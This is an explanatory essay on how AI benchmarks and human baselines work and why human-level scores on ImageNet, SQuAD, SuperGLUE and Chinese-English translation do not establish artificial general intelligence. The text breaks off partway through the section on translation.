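# Measuring AI progress by task benchmarks, and why human-level scores do not settle whether general intelligence has been achieved

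## Benchmarks, human-level scores and the question they leave open

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems on a task such as naming the object in a photograph or answering questions about a passage of text. Researchers often give people the same items to compare their scores with those of AI systems. AI systems have matched or beaten the human score on many benchmarks, and some people take these results as signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly human breadth and level of ability, is near or already here. OpenAI's president, for example, said in September 2026 that he believed his company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Researchers have not agreed on a definition of AGI or a test for it, so inferring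 AGI from a benchmark score requires considerable further argument.

### How a benchmark produces a score

Suppose a team wants a system that names household objects in pictures. The *task* is the problem as the team specifies it, which here is to give each picture one name from a fixed list. The team collects 1,100 pictures and labels each with the correct name. It uses 1,000 as *training data*, the examples from which the system learns. A program adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The team keeps the other 100 pictures out of training as the *held-out test set*, because it wants to know how the system does on new pictures, and a system could score perfectly on familiar ones just by storing the answers. The system names 93 of the 100 test pictures correctly.

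A *metric* is the rule that turns those answers into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of correct answers, which here is 93% (an error rate of 7%). Other metrics can give a very different number for the same answers. If 90 of the 100 pictures show cups and ten show keys, and the system named every cup but only three of the keys, its accuracy is still 93%. A metric that averaged its scores on cups (100%) and keys (30%) would give 65%.

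The team's 100 pictures are not yet a benchmark in the full sense. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) uses the word only for a dataset and metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way of comparing methods. A benchmark usually also has a public leaderboard that ranks systems by score.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish the error on the test items, which the team can count, from the expected error, which is the average the system would make over an endless supply of pictures from the same source. The first is a fair estimate of the second if the test pictures are independent of the system (which rules out training on them), are drawn independently from one unchanging source, and are numerous enough. With 100 pictures, a score of 93% is compatible with a long-run accuracy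 anywhere from about 86% to 97%; with 10,000, the same score would be accurate to within about half a point. The conditions can be relaxed a little if the margins are widened, but even when all three hold, they support a conclusion only about more pictures of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat any broader inference as resting on the score plus further assumptions, which need their own evidence.

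A *human baseline* is the score of a particular group of people on the same benchmark under stated conditions. If the team shows its 100 pictures to a dozen volunteers and they average 91 correct, the system has beaten the baseline by two pictures, a gap that luck could easily produce. Researchers say a system has reached *human parity* when its score equals the baseline or when the difference between them is not statistically significant.

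Benchmarking grew out of impatience with grand claims. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" over one summer. The American defence research agency DARPA, which had supported their research and much other work in the field, later had to decide whether its funding had produced any progress. In the 1980s it introduced the Common Task Framework, in which competitors worked on the same narrow problem with public training data, and a referee scored their entries on data they had not seen. Speech recognition and machine translation adopted it early. According to Raji and colleagues, researchers who had once updated their results twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour.

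The framework served narrow practical tasks, where one could ask whether the test resembled the job. Their complaint is that researchers then applied it to "visual understanding" and "language understanding", which have no particular job to compare the test with. The paper's title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Raji and colleagues object to treating any finite, particular collection of items as a measure of a general ability, though they do not deny that benchmarks are useful.

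### Progress and achievement

"The error rate fell from 10% to 5%" is a claim of *progress*, meaning improvement on some measure. Anyone with the two sets of answers can check it without first agreeing on what seeing is. "The system can see as well as a person" is a claim of *achievement*, meaning that the system meets a yes-or-no condition. Checking it requires a definition of seeing, which might include judging distances and noticing that a cup is about to fall off a table as well as naming the cup. It also requires a threshold, since people differ in how well they see and the same person does worse when tired, and a test that fits both the definition and the threshold.

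The error rate can fall from 5% to 2.5% and then to 1.25%, and each drop will be real, but none of these rates marks the point at which a system begins to see like a person. A human baseline does not mark that point either, though it appears to, which is probably why people use it. If volunteers make errors on 5% of the pictures, a system matches them when its error rate reaches 5%. That is a real achievement, but it shows only that the system made no more mistakes than those people on those pictures.

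MNIST is an old benchmark of small grey images of handwritten digits. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers regard the benchmark as "solved". It has reached *saturation*, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. A system can score this well on MNIST without being able to read a handwritten letter or recognise a face.

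Unlike the MNIST task, AGI has no agreed definition. Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that there is no reliable way to identify a goal this poorly defined.

### Three definitions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. Melanie Mitchell, also of the Santa Fe Institute, describes it in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue. That IBM machine beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, a game long associated with intelligence, but could do nothing else. The word "general" was therefore meant from the start to exclude success at a single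 task. It is harder to say what the word should include, and three well-known answers would each call for a different test.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a concept of intelligence that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and disembodied programs. They based their definition on what experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to its actions with observations and rewards. The definition emphasizes the range of environments. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter statement of the same idea, explains that intelligence is the ability to cope with possibilities nobody could wholly anticipate, rather than with one fixed and known environment.

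The mathematical version calculates the total reward an agent can expect in every environment that a computer program could generate, then adds up the weighted results. Each environment's weight is 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Simple environments therefore count for more, and an environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much. No method can compute K in every case, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A practical test based on the same idea would give a system many unfamiliar problems and record how much reward it earned. The formula assigns a value to every agent, from the simplest reactive program to an ideal agent, but it doesn't specify the value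 at which general intelligence begins.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Judging whether a system meets this definition would require evidence from actual work about whether it can do the jobs, how well, and with how little supervision. A bar exam score is relevant only as a rough predictor of performance in a law office. The word "most" sets a threshold, but the charter does not specify whether to count occupations, hours or wages, and the three counts could give different dates for when AGI is achieved.

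**Matching people across cognitive tasks.** Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this description and criticises it, partly because it leaves out physical tasks such as walking. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more specific, requiring AGI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human cognition, including reasoning, visual processing and storing new long-term memories, and adapts psychologists' tests of people to measure them. A total score of 100% signifies AGI. The paper says that it defines human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that its score does not directly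 predict automation.

A system might draft contracts and diagnose illnesses better than most professionals but remember nothing from one day to the next. It would not qualify as generally intelligent under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because long-term memory storage is one of their ten required abilities. Under the charter, the answer would depend on how much paid work the system could do without that kind of memory, perhaps using written notes to compensate. Legg and Hutter's measure would give the system some value, but that value would not settle whether it had general intelligence.

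Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on a claim from a real dispute, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, while those based on psychological testing or on the efficiency of learning new skills did not. The claim could not be judged by the economic definition because evidence that the systems had replaced labour was lacking. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, and says that others still need to repeat it, so the verdicts deserve caution. But it is hard to dispute that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" is incomplete until someone states which humans, which tasks, and what help and effort each side may use.

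### From a score to a date

A person's test score is often reasonable evidence of wider ability. Legg and Hutter point out that ordinary intelligence tests give stable results and predict later academic performance quite well. But that evidence comes from people. A person who can pass a bar exam can almost always hold a conversation and remember it the next day, so examiners don't need to test for those abilities. Mitchell warns in Scientific American that a machine with a similar score may not be able to do what a person with that score could. Arithmetic is an old example. Legg and Hutter note that numerical calculation, once a hallmark of human intelligence, turned out to be trivial for machines.

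The full argument from a benchmark to the arrival of AGI consists of five claims, and each can fail in its own way.

1. *The system scores well on the benchmark.* The training data may contain the test items or close copies of them, a fault known as *contamination*, so that the score partly reflects memory.
2. *It beats people on that benchmark.* The people behind the baseline may have been few, unpractised or hurried, or may have worked under conditions unlike the system's.
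3. *It has the ability that the benchmark is named after.* The items may contain a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer without the ability, as when every boat in a set of pictures sits on blue water.
4. *It has general intelligence.* Ability on the tested tasks, however many there are, may not extend to tasks that nobody tested.
5. *The goal was reached at some date.* Someone may have chosen the definition, or drawn the line, after seeing the score.

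The third claim concerns *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Companies mostly evaluate their systems on a suite of task-specific benchmarks, according to Kathy McKeown, who works on natural language processing at Columbia University and is quoted in Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that people take performance across such suites as evidence for or against general intelligence. A suite makes the fourth claim more plausible than a single test would, but it also creates more chances for the earlier faults, because every benchmark in it needs clean data and a fair baseline.

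Even good evidence for each claim would not be enough. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two sound inferences can form an unsound chain, because one study's conclusion may not match the next study's starting point. Suppose one experiment shows that a system names objects in photographs better than people do, and another shows that people who name objects well are also good at spotting hazards on the road. Even if both experiments are excellent, they do not show that the system will spot hazards, because the second experiment tested people. Reynolds gives a real case in which vendors advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found such content in answers to more than 17% of queries.

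## Image recognition: how a task becomes a score and a human baseline

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, each with a label that names something in the picture. From 2010 to 2017, computer vision researchers judged their methods by a yearly competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which used part of the collection as a benchmark. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research announced that its system made fewer errors on this benchmark than people do. That comparison depended on how the organisers had chosen and labelled the pictures, how they scored the answers, and which people they had tested.

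### The pictures and the thousand categories

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers built the collection. They started from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog". They searched for each concept's synonyms on several image search engines. To find more pictures, they added words from the parent concept ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

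Search engines return many irrelevant pictures, so the builders paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a batch of candidate pictures with the definition of one concept and marked the pictures that contained it. Several workers voted on each picture, and the builders collected more votes for concepts that were harder to agree on, such as "Burmese cat" compared with "cat". The workers only confirmed or rejected a proposed name instead of naming what they saw, and *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) treats this difference as a main source of problems with the labels.

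The competition used 1,000 of ImageNet's 21,841 concepts. Its predecessor, PASCAL VOC, had only 20 categories, and the organisers wanted a far larger test that also required systems to distinguish similar-looking things. In the first year they drew categories at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. No category could include another, so a list with "whippet" could not also contain "dog". They changed 321 categories in 2011, partly because some, such as "New Zealand beach", were hard to locate within a picture, and in 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. Nothing in this procedure required the number to be 1,000, which is simply a convenient round number. The final list includes about 120 kinds of dog, along with "velvet", "restaurant" and "letter opener", so it is not a representative sample of what people use vision for.

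From 2012 the list and the pictures stayed the same. Competitors received about 1.2 million labelled pictures for training and 50,000 for checking their work. The organisers kept the labels of 100,000 test pictures secret and used them to score entries on their own server.

### How top-5 error works

Each test picture has one official label, even if it shows several things, so a system could name an object that is in the picture and still be marked wrong. To allow for this, the organisers let a system give five answers per picture and counted the picture as correct if any of them matched the label.

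Suppose a photograph shows a strawberry next to an apple, and its official label is "strawberry". A system answers, in order of confidence, "Granny Smith", "lemon", "strawberry", "fig" and "mixing bowl". The third answer matches the label, so the response counts as correct. Under *top-1 error*, which is based only on the most confident answer, the same response would count as a mistake, although there is an apple in the photograph.

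In symbols, let d(i, j) be 0 if the system's j-th answer for picture i matches the label and 1 if it does not. For the strawberry picture the five values are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The metric takes the smallest of the five, here 0, and averages these minimums over all N pictures:

top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(i, j)

A system that misses the label with all five answers on 6,660 of the 100,000 test pictures has a top-5 error of 6.66%.

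Allowing five answers also makes some of the test easier than it looks. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* that the list of categories contains five kinds of turtle. A system that recognises a turtle can name all five and be sure of a point without being able to tell them apart.

### The winning scores

The winning entry had a top-5 error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto cut it to 16.4%, while the runner-up had an error of 26.2%. Their system, AlexNet, was a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers. It learned from the pixels, whereas its rivals relied on visual features that researchers had designed by hand. Nearly everyone switched to the new method, and the winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. *Introduction to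 Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017, the last year of the classification contest.

This is strong evidence of progress. The test did not change after 2012, and with 100,000 pictures, even a half-point difference between two entries is very unlikely to be luck. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) also note in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that techniques that improved ImageNet scores usually helped with other tasks.

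### Two annotators

To obtain a human score, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test picture beside the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example photographs. The person clicked on five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they did not know that the right category was on the list, so the researchers used two annotators who practised first.

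The first annotator practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 test pictures with a top-5 error of 5.1%. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%. They averaged about a minute per picture, though difficult pictures of dogs, birds or monkeys could take several minutes. Almost half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the correct category in the list, so the gap between the two people seems to have been due more to practice than to eyesight.

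The first annotator did better than GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, which had an error rate of 6.8% on the same 1,500 pictures. They also made different kinds of errors. More than a third of the annotator's errors involved fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and another quarter came from forgetting that a category existed. Small or thin objects caused about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's. GoogLeNet also had trouble with colour-filtered photographs.

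The 5.1% error that researchers later quoted as human performance is therefore the score of one person after one round of practice. If the organisers had published only the second annotator's 12.0%, the 2013 winner, at 11.7%, could have been reported as beating humans. The organisers also calculated a combined error for the 204 pictures that both people had labelled, counting a picture as correct if either person got it right. The result was 2.4%, which no winning system matched in 2015 but one did in 2017. This combined score is generous, since it allows ten answers per picture instead of five, but it could just as easily be called "human-level". The date of human parity therefore moves by about four years depending on the figure chosen.

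### What the 2015 claim established

In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015), He, Zhang and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the 100,000 test pictures. They wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first result to surpass human-level performance on the challenge. They achieved it by combining the outputs of six networks; their best single network had an error of 5.71%.

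The claim is literally correct, because 4.94% is less than 5.1%, but it is weak as a comparison between a machine and a person. The gap of 0.16 percentage points amounts to two or three of the annotator's 1,500 pictures. A sample of that size can only place the annotator's long-run error rate between about 4% and 6%, so the result does not show that the system was better than even this one person.

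ResNet, a network by the same four researchers, won the competition later that year with an error rate of 3.57%. This is stronger evidence, because its lead of about 1.5 points over the annotator is too large to be explained by the choice of pictures. *Introduction to Computer Vision* names ResNet as the first system to beat the human figure, overlooking the earlier 4.94%. However, that figure is only one person's score, on a task that includes telling apart 120 kinds of dog.

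Although their paper's title contains the words "Surpassing Human-Level Performance", He and colleagues wrote that the result does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision at recognising objects in general. They added that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday categories that people find trivial. Their system made no errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but it missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

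### When the label is the problem

All of these scores measure agreement with the official labels. Russakovsky and colleagues checked the labels of 1,500 test pictures and found only five errors (0.3%). But a label can correctly name something in the picture and still be a poor standard for judging answers.

Beyer and colleagues describe three ways this happens. Many pictures show several objects, but the label names only one. Some labels looked plausible to a worker who saw no alternatives, but another label fits better. For example, a picture labeled "quill" shows a feather boa, and one labeled "passenger car" shows a school bus. And some categories are effectively duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook". Shankar and colleagues found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the ImageNet pictures they reviewed. One of these, officially labeled "picket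 fence", shows a groom and a woman in a gown in the foreground.

To find out how much this matters, Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the 50,000 validation pictures. They took suggestions from six image-recognition systems and kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it, which left 24,889 pictures to check. Five people checked each picture, answering yes, no or maybe to up to eight suggested labels. A statistical model then weighted the answers by how reliable each rater seemed to be. This gave 46,837 pictures one or more acceptable labels. The other 3,163 had none and were dropped.

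When scored against the new sets, the original ImageNet labels were right 90.02% of the time. Two recent systems agreed with the raters slightly more often than those labels did, at 90.55% and 90.54%. The second system may have gained from being one of the six that suggested labels to the raters, but the first was not among them. The new raters were not experts and made mistakes of their own, so the 10% of original labels counted as wrong is not a true error rate for ImageNet.

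The study also found evidence that systems learn the labellers' habits. Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A system that recognised everything and picked one of the correct names at random would match the official label "desktop computer" only about 30% of the time. Two of the best systems matched it 71.1% of the time. They had evidently learned cues to which of several correct names the ImageNet process tends to assign, which was possible because the training and test labels came from the same process. Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the recent gains came from exploiting such biases. A one-point gain on the old labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the systems they compared, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

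### What a gap of 0.2 points can mean

Suppose each system gives one answer per picture and 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a figure between the organisers' 0.3% and the 10% that the later raters did not confirm. In a test of 100,000 pictures, 5,000 labels would be wrong, and a system that named every picture correctly would score 95%.

Suppose system A beats system B by 0.2 percentage points, or 200 pictures. A may be better at recognising things. But the two could also be equally good on the 95,000 correctly labelled pictures, with A reproducing the wrong label on 200 more of the other 5,000, a difference of only four percentage points on the mislabelled pictures. A would then rank higher because of 200 wrong answers, even though B may have been right about some of those pictures. A test of statistical significance would not reveal this, because it assesses whether the gap would persist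 with more pictures of the same kind. The gap would persist, since those pictures would have the same faulty labels.

A small gap between scores can still be meaningful despite the 5% label error rate. If the errors are random, they lower both systems' scores by about the same amount and the ranking stands. If they follow a pattern, a system can learn it from a million training labels. A person who has practised on 500 pictures has much less chance to learn it, so patterned errors tend to favour the machine. In the 2015 comparison, even random errors matter, because the gap amounted to only two or three pictures in the annotator's sample, and the organisers had found five wrong labels in that sample.

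### A fairer contest

Shankar and colleagues spent a year on a better comparison. Three of them reviewed 182,597 answers from 72 systems on about 40,000 pictures and decided which were acceptable. They wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and asked a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience about the hardest breeds. After a six-month break, these three and two newcomers trained on 3,000 other pictures. All five then labelled 2,000 test pictures over 28 days. Each person and system gave one answer per picture, and any acceptable label counted as correct.

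On the 1,000 pictures that came from ImageNet itself, the results were as follows:

| Person or system | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.0–98.2 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 94.9–97.3 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9 |
| FixRes (system) | 95.5% | 94.0–96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.1–96.0 |
| AdvProp (system) | 93.6% | 91.9–95.0 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 90.0–93.5 |
| ResNet-50 (system) | 84.2% | 81.8–86.4 |

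Persons A, B and C had helped decide which labels were acceptable, which could have given them an advantage, but E, who had never seen the test pictures before, scored highest. FixRes, which had trained on a billion additional photographs from Instagram, scored about the same as the people. Shankar and colleagues used better-trained people and a fairer metric than the 2015 comparison, and all five labellers scored 3 to 9 points above the systems of early 2015, when the claims of superhuman accuracy first appeared.

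The overall score also hides a split. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects the best person was right more than 99% of the time and the best system 95%. People lost most of their points on animals, especially dogs. Had the organisers not added the extra breeds in 2012, the people's lead would probably have been larger. (The other 1,000 pictures came from a newly collected test set, on which the systems did worse and the people did not.)

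By 2022 systems had improved enough for researchers to inspect each remaining failure by hand. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, did this for a few top systems that scored above 97% on pictures with multiple accepted labels. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct answers, but 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. The researchers collected 68 of the obvious mistakes into a test on which a good system should be nearly perfect, and the systems of the time scored far lower.

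### Testing image understanding in 2026

ImageNet accuracy is no longer the main evidence of how well machines see, but researchers are still correcting its labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) presents another corrected validation set, because earlier corrections disagree and the remaining errors can change which model ranks first. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested language models that also accept images, the kind of system now in common use. Corrected labels raised these models' accuracy by up to 10.8% and removed much of their apparent lag behind specialised image classifiers.

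In newer tests, such models answer questions about a picture instead of choosing a name from a list, and several of these tests compare the models with children. *BabyVision* (2026) covers basic skills that children aged 3 to 12 have, such as spotting a difference, following a line and judging where things are in space, and reports a substantial gap between models and people. *KidVis* (2026) compares 20 models with children aged 6 and 7 on ten kinds of elementary task and also finds that the children do much better. In the *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which uses problems from primary-school assessments in Zambia and India, models scored from near chance to 78% and did worst on folding, reflecting and rotating shapes.

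All three tests date from January and February 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so the gap may well be smaller now. In these tests, models that could already answer difficult questions about pictures still did worse than six-year-olds on some simple ones. An ImageNet score could not have revealed this weakness, because ImageNet tests only whether a model can name what is in a picture.

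## Language: how claims of human parity were made and tested

The human score for ImageNet came from one practised annotator. Builders of language benchmarks instead hired crowd workers, sometimes thousands, and had to decide how to train and pay them, how to combine their answers and what to do when they disagreed. Between 2018 and 2021, systems passed the human score on several of these benchmarks, and Microsoft announced that its machine translation had reached parity with professional translators. All of these claims depended on choices that researchers could reasonably have made differently.

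### SQuAD: finding the answer in a paragraph

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it, and highlighted the shortest piece of text that answered each one. A system receives the paragraph and the question and has to pick out the same text. For example, one paragraph about the weather comes with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity".

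The benchmark has two metrics. *Exact match* is the share of questions on which the system's answer is identical to one of the answers that people gave, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". *F1* gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the system's words that also appear in the human answer, and R is the share of the human answer's words that the system found, then

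F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If one person highlights "monsoon trough" and a system answers "movement of the monsoon trough", the system scores 0 on exact match. Its precision is 0.5, because two of its four words (not counting "the") are in the human answer. Its recall is 1, because it includes both words of the human answer. This gives an F1 of about 0.67. If several people answered the question, the system's F1 is the highest it gets against any of their answers.

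To get a human score, Rajpurkar and colleagues had at least two more workers answer each test question. They treated the second answer to each question as the human "prediction" and the remaining answers as correct. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. They say most of the mismatches behind the 23% human "error" were like their "monsoon trough" example, in which two people differed over whether to include a few inessential words. On the development questions, people had an F1 of 95.4% when the answer was a person's name but only 82.4% when it was a verb phrase, where the boundaries are less obvious.

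This procedure slightly favoured the systems, because a system could match any of the three recorded answers, while a worker could match only the other two. The workers were also rushed, with a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes and pay of $9 an hour. As on ImageNet, a system could also learn the labellers' habits from its training data.

Other papers report different human scores. The paper that introduced *NewsQA* (2016), a similar benchmark built from news stories, gives a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD "using a different methodology", while SQuAD's makers found 90.5% on their development questions. For version 1.1 of SQuAD, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives human scores of 82.304% on exact match and 91.221% on F1, well above the original pair of scores.

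Those last two numbers were on the public leaderboard in January 2018, when Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba each submitted a system that beat the human score on exact match, with 82.650% and 82.440% respectively. News outlets announced that computers could now read better than humans. On F1, however, both systems scored about 88.5%, nearly three points below the human figure. Alibaba's lead on exact match came to about a dozen questions out of roughly 10,000, and chance can move a score on a test that size by most of a point. Against the *NewsQA* figure, though, the systems were already well ahead on F1 too.

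The systems' lead later became too large to put down to luck. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 the best systems were 8.3 points ahead on exact match (NLU is natural language understanding). This shows that a system can beat a crowd worker at predicting which words another crowd worker will highlight. That takes some reading ability, but much less than the headlines implied, because nearly every paragraph contained the answer and a system could assume it was there. SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the paragraph did not answer, so systems could no longer assume this. Its makers also gave people a minute per question and took a majority vote over about five answers. Systems passed this human score too, by 4.1 points.

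### GLUE and SuperGLUE: one average for many tasks

A system that does well on SQuAD may be good at little else, so in 2018 researchers combined nine English tasks into a benchmark called GLUE and ranked systems by their average score. Systems passed the human average in little more than a year. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with harder tasks. A task with two metrics is scored by their average, and two small diagnostic sets are reported separately. The overall score is the average of the eight main tasks with equal weight, so MultiRC, with 166 test items, counts as much as ReCoRD, with 10,000. People scored 89.8 overall.

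The table lists the main tasks with the scores that Declerck and colleagues took from the leaderboard. It shows only one metric for tasks that have two.

| Task | What the reader has to do | People | Best of the top five systems | Share of the test that people took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 | 3% |
| CB | Decide whether a text supports a claim | 95.8 | 98.6 | 40% |
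| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 100.0 | 99.4 | 20% |
| MultiRC | Mark each proposed answer true or false | 81.8 | 89.6 | 100% |
| ReCoRD | Fill a gap in a statement about a news story | 91.7 | 96.4 | 100% |
| RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 93.6 | 96.0 | 17% |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense twice | 80.0 | 77.7 | 21% |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 98.6 | 100% |

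Several teams produced the human scores, using different methods. The SuperGLUE team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for four of the main tasks and both diagnostic sets, paying $23.75 an hour. Workers first practised on 30 examples of a task and could continue only if they completed five practice assignments and scored at or above the median. Five workers then answered each question in a sample, usually of 100, and their majority vote counted as the human answer.

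The human baselines for the other four tasks came from earlier papers. RTE's workers practised on 20 examples, needed 65% to qualify and earned $17 an hour. ReCoRD's 2,257 workers earned about $3.60 an hour. MultiRC's baseline was the majority vote of four native speakers, whose pay was not reported. WiC also had four annotators, but its human score is the average of their individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%.

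A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If five workers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. Real workers tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is usually smaller. Even so, the human score on WiC represents one typical person, while the one on RTE represents a small committee. SuperGLUE's overall human score of 89.8 averages the two kinds of score together.

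In January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3 and a system from Google 90.2. Microsoft's researchers said their model was still far from human-level understanding of language. Leads this small can depend on a single task. PaLM, a later Google model and one of the top five in the table, averaged about half a point above people on the scores shown there, but without MultiRC it would have averaged about half a point below them. The leading system, VEGA v2, would have stayed ahead of people without MultiRC, so that task doesn't explain every score above the human average. But a task that can change the result needs a reliable human score, and MultiRC's is one of the more doubtful ones.

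### The 2023 re-examination

Declerck and colleagues examined these baselines to see whether the systems deserved to be called superhuman. Their most basic objection is that on most SuperGLUE tasks, people and systems answered different sets of questions. On BoolQ, the systems answered all 3,245 questions, while people answered only 100. People scored 89%, but with so few questions, their long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 94%, which includes the best system's 92.4%. The same problem affects the tasks where people scored higher. Their perfect score on 100 COPA questions does not show that they are better than a system that scored 99.4% on all 500.

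They also object to the low pay. They suggest that $3.60 an hour may be one reason for the large gap between people and systems on ReCoRD, and that poor pay could also explain why people made errors on 18.2% of MultiRC's true-or-false judgements. No experiment supports either suggestion, and measuring the effect of pay would require repeating the test at a higher wage.

There is more direct evidence that some answer keys are wrong. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is yes. In a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so a careful reader, who would mark both the same way, must get one wrong.

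Some of WiC's questions seem to have no settled answer. WiC took its example sentences from dictionaries and similar resources, on the assumption that these would keep a word's senses clearly apart. At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 participants tried six of the items. One asked whether "line" means the same thing in "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" and in "A dedicated line". The official answer is yes, but 14 people said no and 11 said yes. If experts in language technology split almost evenly, disputable official answers are probably a large part of why humans score only 80% on the task.

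Nangia and Bowman (2019), whose earlier work on GLUE Declerck and colleagues describe, tried to remove such items by keeping only the questions on which all five annotators agreed. People's scores relative to the systems' rose by more than three points on average. On some tasks, the systems did worse on these clearer questions than on the whole test, which suggests that some of their points had come from quirks of the data (the next section covers such shortcuts). But the filter favours people, because it removes the questions on which they disagreed.

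Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman. They also say that nobody could claim people were still better without results from a fair test. Better-paid readers might have outscored the models on MultiRC, or they might have improved by two points and still scored lower.

### Chinese to English: the parity claim of 2018

Translation is harder to score than reading comprehension because a sentence can have more good translations than any answer key can list, so researchers often ask people to judge the translations. In March 2018, a Microsoft team did this in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan and colleagues, 2018). They used about 2,000 sentences from a public test set of news stories and commissioned new translations from professionals. Bilingual crowd workers then saw a Chinese sentence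 with one English version and rated the translation from 0 to 100.

Hassan and colleagues considered a system to have reached human parity if there was no statistically significant difference between the ratings of its translations and those of human translations. Their best systems met this criterion and also scored significantly higher than translations by non-professionals.

Two groups retested the claim within months, using the translations Microsoft had published. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, changed the raters and the unit of text they judged. They hired professional translators and showed them a human and a machine translation side by side, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole documents. The translators chose the better one for adequacy (whether it conveys the meaning of the Chinese) or for fluency (whether it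 is good English).

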